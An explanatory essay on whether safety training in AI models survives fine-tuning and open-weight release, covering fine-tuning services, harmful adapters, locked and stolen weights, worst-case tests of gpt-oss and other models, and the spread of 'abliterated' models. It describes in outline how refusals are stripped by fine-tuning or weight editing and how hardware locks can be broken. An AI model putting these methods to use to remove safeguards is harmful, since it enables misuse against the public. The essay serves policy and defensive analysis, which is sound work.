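A filter protects against a customer only if the customer can't turn it off. Customers can't change Microsoft's checks on fine-tuning, but according to its *Default safety policies*, they can configure all of its everyday filters on requests and answers. Microsoft has good reason to allow this, since a hospital or a crime novelist may need a model that discusses injuries in detail. But if a provider lets customers loosen the filters on models they have trained, it is relying on the checks it made before deployment.

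Account records can show patterns that single checks miss, such as repeated failed uploads, an unusual number of near-identical questions, or several accounts with the same payment card. They also make a mediocre audit more useful, because when detection closes the account, the attacker needs a new identity for each further try. If an auditor catches 56.2% of attempts and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 44% chance of getting through on the first try and an 82% chance of getting through at least once in three tries. These figures are only a rough guide, because some kinds of attack are much easier to detect than others, so the attempts aren't really independent.

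Protecting customers' privacy can make misuse harder to detect. Microsoft says that its fine-tuning checks record only whether the customer can deploy the model, and that it does not store training data in connection with them. A customer who uploads medical notes will welcome that, but it leaves Microsoft with less data to compare if a suspicious pattern emerges only over several uploads.

The clearest change at any provider since these findings is the closing of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI gives no reason in its retirement schedule, so the closing is not evidence that it was responding to the research. Closing a service ends both the attacks through it and all honest use. Some customers will presumably switch to open-weight models, where nobody screens their data or tests the result.

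### Honest customers and downloaded add-ons

A fine-tuning service works best in what Rosati and colleagues call the "safety regime", where nobody is attacking. An honest customer whose model fails a test will correct the data and try again, or add safe examples if the provider suggests it. The developer's checks are like a medical checkup, and better safety data in the next training run can reasonably be compared to a booster.

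How much fine-tuning damages a model's safety varies a lot with the data. In the simulation with mathematics problems, even the model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers only 2.1% of the time after being tuned on purely harmless data. Qi and colleagues had found a much larger effect with everyday instructions. A provider can't tell from the topic alone which uploads will do damage, so it makes sense to test every tuned model.

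In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues list attackers who publish corrupted adapters, along with those who slip examples into training data, edit weights or use a service. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior when a user attaches it. This attack has a different kind of victim, a user who may only want better legal summaries and doesn't know that the adapter also does something else.

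A harmful adapter downloaded from a stranger is the closest case in the field to an ordinary infection, because the user wants the model to stay safe and the harm comes from someone else. Immunizing the original weights may not help, because the stranger could study them while making the adapter. A check that runs separately from the model would help if the user runs it, and a website that hosts adapters could test them before offering them for download.

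### Hosted training and vetted users

Some companies rent out the systems used for training and let customers choose the method. With Tinker, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, customers write their own training programs and the company runs the calculations on its computers. The models are open-weight, so a customer the company turns away can train the same model elsewhere.

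The same arrangement with a closed model would leave the provider with partial control. The customer would choose the examples, the training goal and the size of the steps, which removes the protection that BECON gets from fixed settings. The provider would have to inspect training programs as well as data, and a purpose is easier to hide in a program than in a list of questions and answers. But the provider would still see every step, could stop the job and could filter the finished model's answers. It would lose all of these controls if the customer were allowed to download the finished model, so the right to export the weights matters more than the choice of training method.

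A developer can also give the weights to a few recipients it trusts, such as university researchers or a hospital, under a contract. Technically, this is the same as any other download, so the recipients can edit everything and choose whether to keep any filter running. The developer relies on their good faith and on knowing who they are to protect the model.

Legal terms alone are weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that developers can often do little to enforce the licenses of open-weight models, and cites the alleged military use of Meta's models in China, which Meta's license prohibits. A contract with a named hospital is easier to enforce than a license that anyone can accept with a click, but it can't bring back a leaked copy, as Meta found when the original Llama leaked.

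The vaccine comparison may also overlook what matters most with vetted users. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might want the model because it lacks the usual refusals. The developer then has to protect the building and the people with access to it, and whether the model would resist retraining matters less.

### Locked weights

A lock would let customers run a model on their own computers without being able to edit it. The most developed version uses trusted hardware, meaning chips with a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It would work roughly like this:

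1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer.
2. The customer's chip proves to the developer that it is genuine and is running approved software. This is the hardware attestation that Rosati and colleagues suggested.
3. The developer sends the key to the chip, which decrypts the weights only inside its protected area.
4. The approved software answers requests. It can include a filter, and it can refuse to train the model or allow only training that the developer has approved.

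The developer could even make the key expire, so that the customer has to renew it. This would restore something like the ability to recall a model. But the customer loses much of what makes open-weight models attractive, including the freedom to study and change them.

The components needed to lock weights already exist. Nvidia has sold AI chips with a protected mode since the H100, and cloud companies use similar features to keep one customer's data away from other customers and from their own staff. Those uses depend on the person with physical access to the machine being fairly trustworthy. Locked weights would have to withstand attacks by the machine's owner, who can open the case and take as long as necessary.

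Current chips protect poorly against such an owner. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. They showed that it could also undermine the protected mode of Nvidia's chips. Trusted hardware is therefore good enough for companies that intend to follow the rules and against attackers who can only reach it over a network, but not yet for guarding weights that a government or a well-organized criminal group badly wants. Doctorow's point about copy protection also applies, because one successful attack is enough to put an unlocked copy on the internet.

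Encryption without special chips is much further from practical use. In principle, a customer's computer could calculate with encrypted weights without decrypting them. But the known methods have been far too slow for large language models, and functional encryption, the type Rosati and colleagues mention, is still mostly limited to theory and small demonstrations.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights from a developer's computers leaves behind the rest of the service, including the filters, the auditor and the account records. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI and Anthropic the rating "frontier model weights protected", which distinguishes companies that keep their best weights private from companies that publish them. The rating doesn't mean that nobody could steal the weights.

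If a closed model's weights are stolen, only the protections built into them remain, so the developer has a reason to use immunization and data filtering as well. The usual objection, that immunization interferes with honest fine-tuning, is weaker here. The developer could run a version that is very hard to train, such as one treated with SpecDef, on the many computers that serve the public, and keep the original somewhere more secure for its own training. A thief who reached only the public-facing machines would get the version that is hard to train.

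This would do little more than delay attackers. People who can steal a leading model's weights probably have the skill and computing power to undo a treatment like SpecDef, and they can work on it in private for as long as they like. Data filtering would probably delay them longer, but the developer would have to be willing to sell a model that lacks the filtered knowledge.

### The settings compared

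The table lists honest and malicious customers of the same service separately because they have the same powers but different aims. "Outside defense" means any filter, test or monitor that works independently of the model's weights. The last column gives the verdict on the vaccine comparison.

| Setting | Who chooses the data | Who chooses the method | Who can edit the weights | Does an outside defense keep running? | Can the developer withdraw access? | Does the comparison hold? |
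|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service, honest customer | Customer | Developer, apart from a few settings | Developer | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| Fine-tuning service, malicious customer | Customer | Developer, apart from a few settings | Developer | Yes, if the customer can't turn it off | Yes | In part: the examples can undo the model's own protection, but the service can respond |
| Hosted training with detailed control | Customer | Customer | Developer, until the customer exports them | Yes, until export | Yes, until export | In part, and fails after export |
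| Locked weights | Customer, if the lock allows training | Developer | Nobody outside the developer, while the lock holds | Yes, while the lock holds | Yes, if the key expires | In part, and fails if someone breaks the lock |
| Weights given to vetted users | User | User | User | Only if the user runs one | Only by contract | In part, because it relies on trust |
| Open-weight model, honest user | User | User | User | Only if the user runs one | No | In part: the protection may survive ordinary training, but nothing responds if it doesn't |
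| Open-weight model, attacker | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | No | No | Fails |
| Stolen weights | Thief | Thief | Thief | No | No | Fails |

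## The view that release decisions should assume safeguards will be removed

Anyone who steals a closed model's weights or downloads an open-weight model can remove any safeguards in the weights. One response is for the developer to assume this will happen and, before release, fine-tune a private copy to be as dangerous as a realistic attacker could make it. The developer then judges whether the world could cope with that version. If it could, the developer can release the model even if its refusals won't last. If it couldn't, the developer keeps the weights private, at least until society is better prepared.

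This changes what a safety test has to measure. Developers of open-weight models have often reported how readily a model refuses harmful requests, but those results apply only to the version they release, and an attacker will use a modified one.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, also covers AI that improves itself, but the team left that out because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level.

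They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialized data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. The simulated attack first cut the model's refusals to nearly 0% without reducing its general ability. It then tried to add skill in each field, training a biology copy with a web browser and expert material and a cybersecurity copy on 264 hacking puzzles.

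One biology test asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy scored above the experts' level of about 20%. A developer who tested only the released version would have learned nothing from this test about what the model knew.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk. In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse.

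| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that people rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Explaining failures in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

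SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with the team. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Every version scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed any task without hints from the testers. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many tries on a private copy of the software, but doing so on a live system would attract attention.

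According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the "High" level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biology capabilities of open-weight models. An internal advisory group concluded that the model did not reach "High" even with strong fine-tuning. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near its level. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

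The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models in the comparison. That makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others, which strengthens the conclusion that the release added little. But the test did not show how dangerous the others could become with fine-tuning. The conclusion about the "High" level is less secure, because it depends on how much ability the team brought out. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology, so the threshold was not distant.

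### Inkling and staged release

Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind Tinker, released the weights of its first model in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) gives its size as 975 billion weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the assessment, which had three parts:

- The company ran its own tests for a wide range of harms, including weapons and hacking.
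- Four outside organizations tested the model before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.
- A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the model's worst-case abilities.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

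The company argues for releasing more capable models in stages. Defenders need to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but everyone who gets access is also a possible attacker. A developer can begin with monitored access, a fine-tuning service or a vetted group of defenders, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. Waiting keeps both options open, because a developer can't take back published weights. A model that is too risky to release today may become acceptable once society's defenses improve.

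Thinking Machines applied this to its next model. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could use and fine-tune the model through Tinker from November 5, and the company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. A schedule like this helps with testing more than with preparing society, because a week may be long enough to discover that a model has failed a test but is far too short for thousands of organizations to study the model and repair their software.

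### What developers are supposed to test

Casper and colleagues also think it is necessary to test altered models, and they want the tests to cover more than fine-tuning. An attacker can also edit or delete a model's weights, merge it with another model, compress it, or train a second model on its answers. Researchers have shown that several of these changes can weaken safeguards, but no standard set of tests covers them all.

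Few developers have reported testing altered versions of their models. Casper and colleagues read the documentation, as of October 2025, for ten widely downloaded model families released that year, each from a different organization. Only OpenAI reported such a test, and no developer mentioned training its model to resist alteration. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't rely on results they haven't seen. The review also predates Inkling.

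The most detailed recent proposal comes from Concordia AI, an organization that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, want developers to weigh four things together:

- where and how freely people can run the model
- who could misuse or alter it
- what a well-equipped attacker could get it to do after fine-tuning
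- how much harm society can withstand

A release is unacceptable when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this and call it a holistic judgment. By this standard, an ability that a company could safely offer through its own service may be too dangerous in a downloadable model, and a model that is too risky to release one year may be acceptable a few years later.

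One proposal sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights, but only if altered versions of the model would also be broadly acceptable. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone it suspends the release.

They cite GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026, as an example of a staged release. Vetted security companies tested it first, broader access followed, and Z.AI published the weights last. By the end of August, a startup called Abliteration was offering a version with the refusals removed, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The startup is named after abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests.

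*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts when Anthropic tested it that September. In a separate test, with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request. These results show that the release should have been judged on the version without refusals, though they don't prove that Z.AI was wrong to release the model.

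Developers don't have to follow any of this advice. 商傳媒 reports that the US government's voluntary safety checks, introduced in August 2026, don't apply to open-source models, and that no federal policy requires developers to build in specific safeguards.

### Herd immunity

Vaccination also protects people who haven't had the vaccine. Suppose each infected person would infect *R₀* others if nobody were immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune, each case leads to only

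*R₀ × (1 − p)*

new ones, and the outbreak shrinks once this falls below 1, which happens when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*R₀*. For measles, with an *R₀* of about 15, the threshold is about 93%. The remaining 7% benefit because the virus has trouble reaching them.

Immunizing most AI models doesn't protect people in this way. A virus infects whomever it reaches, but an attacker can choose among all the available models. The risk therefore depends on the most dangerous model the attacker can get, however many others are protected. Suppose three open-weight models would score 80, 78 and 60 on a test of dangerous ability after the worst fine-tuning an attacker can afford. If the first developer immunizes its model so well that it never exceeds 50, the attacker switches to the second and loses only two points. If the second developer does the same, the attacker's best option scores 60. Immunizing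 the third model would make no difference until the first two were immunized.

This problem is worse because one person can alter a model and publish it for everyone, whereas a measles patient infects people one contact at a time. If the alteration costs $10,000 and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is $1 per user.

Honest users may still get something like herd protection, but only against the accidental loss of safeguards. Many applications build on a few popular models, so if one of these keeps its safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning, all the products based on it benefit, including those whose makers never thought about safety.

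### Counting the altered models

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Heretic is a program that removes refusals automatically. The US radio station WYSU (2026) reports more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

These numbers depend heavily on the search terms. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found 8,608 collections of model files, more than the later counts, because it searched for a longer list of words that included "roleplay". Some of those models may have nothing to do with removing safeguards. Others may be copies of the same altered model in different formats, since more than half came in a format meant for ordinary computers.

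The labels correspond to a difference in behavior. In the same study, 20 representative altered models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, while unaltered models complied with 19.2%.

Download figures are harder to interpret. The law firm Akerman cites a claim by Heretic's creator that people have used the program to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total. One person may download a model many times, for instance whenever they rent a new server, but a company can also download a model once and let thousands of customers use it. Offering uncensored models this way was rare in October 2025, when the service OpenRouter had one among its 529 models, but Abliteration now does it as a business.

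None of these counts measures harm, which would require knowing what people asked the models, whether the answers worked, and whether the same help was available elsewhere. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that security professionals find such models useful, but told Stokel-Walker that they are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Both could be right, and a larger count wouldn't show how much of the demand is legitimate.

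The counts do show that removing safeguards is routine. Akerman describes how a *Financial Times* journalist used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without special equipment. A developer can safely assume that somebody will do this to a popular model.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the 20 most popular providers of altered models accounted for nearly 86% of downloads, so a website that removed a few accounts would make these models harder for casual users to find. Hugging Face bans models designed for unauthorized access or malicious code. In October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for cyberattacks, but left up other altered models from the same account.

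### Later attackers and a moving baseline

A pre-release test can underestimate what attackers will do later. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, their software tools were basic, and they did not try restoring the biology material OpenAI had filtered out. The weights will stay the same for years while training methods and tools improve. A developer can allow for this by releasing only models that score well below the danger level, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

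The million-dollar budget, by contrast, overstates what most attackers can spend. It is still a sensible assumption if one well-funded group could publish its altered model for everyone else to use.

A more serious problem is that both companies partly judged their models against what was already available. If every new open-weight model raises the worst-case score by two points, each developer can reasonably call that a small increase. But after 20 releases the score has risen by 40 points, although nobody decided to allow that. Wallace and colleagues warn about this, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend.

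The comparison also gives the least careful developer too much influence. If one company publishes a dangerous model without testing it, every later developer can truthfully say that its model adds little. A fixed limit on dangerous ability would prevent this, but it would sometimes block a release that would make almost no difference because attackers already have an equally good model. A fixed limit is probably still the better rule for the most severe harms, because a purely relative rule puts no upper limit on how dangerous a released model can be.

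A worst-case test can't make a dangerous model safe. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may reach the "High" level if progress continues, and say that safe releases will then probably need new approaches. Their examples include methods that stop users from tuning a model toward certain tasks, which is the aim of immunization. They cite TAR, Booster, and Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing models.

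The two approaches are compatible, because the test starts from the weights the developer plans to release. If an immunization method could withstand a million-dollar attack, the altered model would score lower on the test, and the developer could count that in the model's favor. The methods outside testers have examined fail against attacks costing a tiny fraction of that amount. For now, a developer whose model fails the test can filter the training data and train again, offer the model only through its own service, or wait. If the developer discovers the danger after publishing the weights, Tse and colleagues can recommend only measures outside the model.

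### What open release does for defenders

The great advantage of measures outside the model is that an attacker can't edit them. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, and software makers can fix flaws before anyone exploits them. These defenses work the same way whether or not the attacker's model refuses harmful requests.

Supporters of open release argue that it helps build such defenses. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can run an open-weight model on their own computers, adapt it, and use it to look for flaws or respond to an attack, without depending on a few companies. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, and testers can practice with the same tools as attackers.

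Defenders sometimes need a model without refusals, too. A security team may want to reproduce an attack on its own network, and a cautious model won't help. In SC Media's *Abliteration AI launches service for uncensored AI models*, a co-founder of the startup says its service lets defenders "move as fast as possible". The startup profits from this argument, but Woodward makes a similar one. 何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks.

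It is uncertain whether defenders gain more than attackers. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits to work on questions like this. The company suspects that some skills, such as detecting attacks and strengthening systems, mainly help defenders, while others, such as exploiting flaws and avoiding detection, mainly help attackers. It asks whether fine-tuning could improve the defensive skills without greatly improving the offensive ones.

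The case for open release is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. Once a defender finds a software flaw, the developer can release an update that fixes it for everyone who installs it, although attackers can still target those who don't. Nobody can update the human body that way, and developing a vaccine or drug takes much longer than fixing a program.

Staged release somewhat weakens the case for full release, because it gives vetted defenders access before attackers get the weights. But the defenders who gain most from full release are those a developer would be unlikely to vet, such as a small hospital's only computer technician or a security team in a country where the developer does no business.
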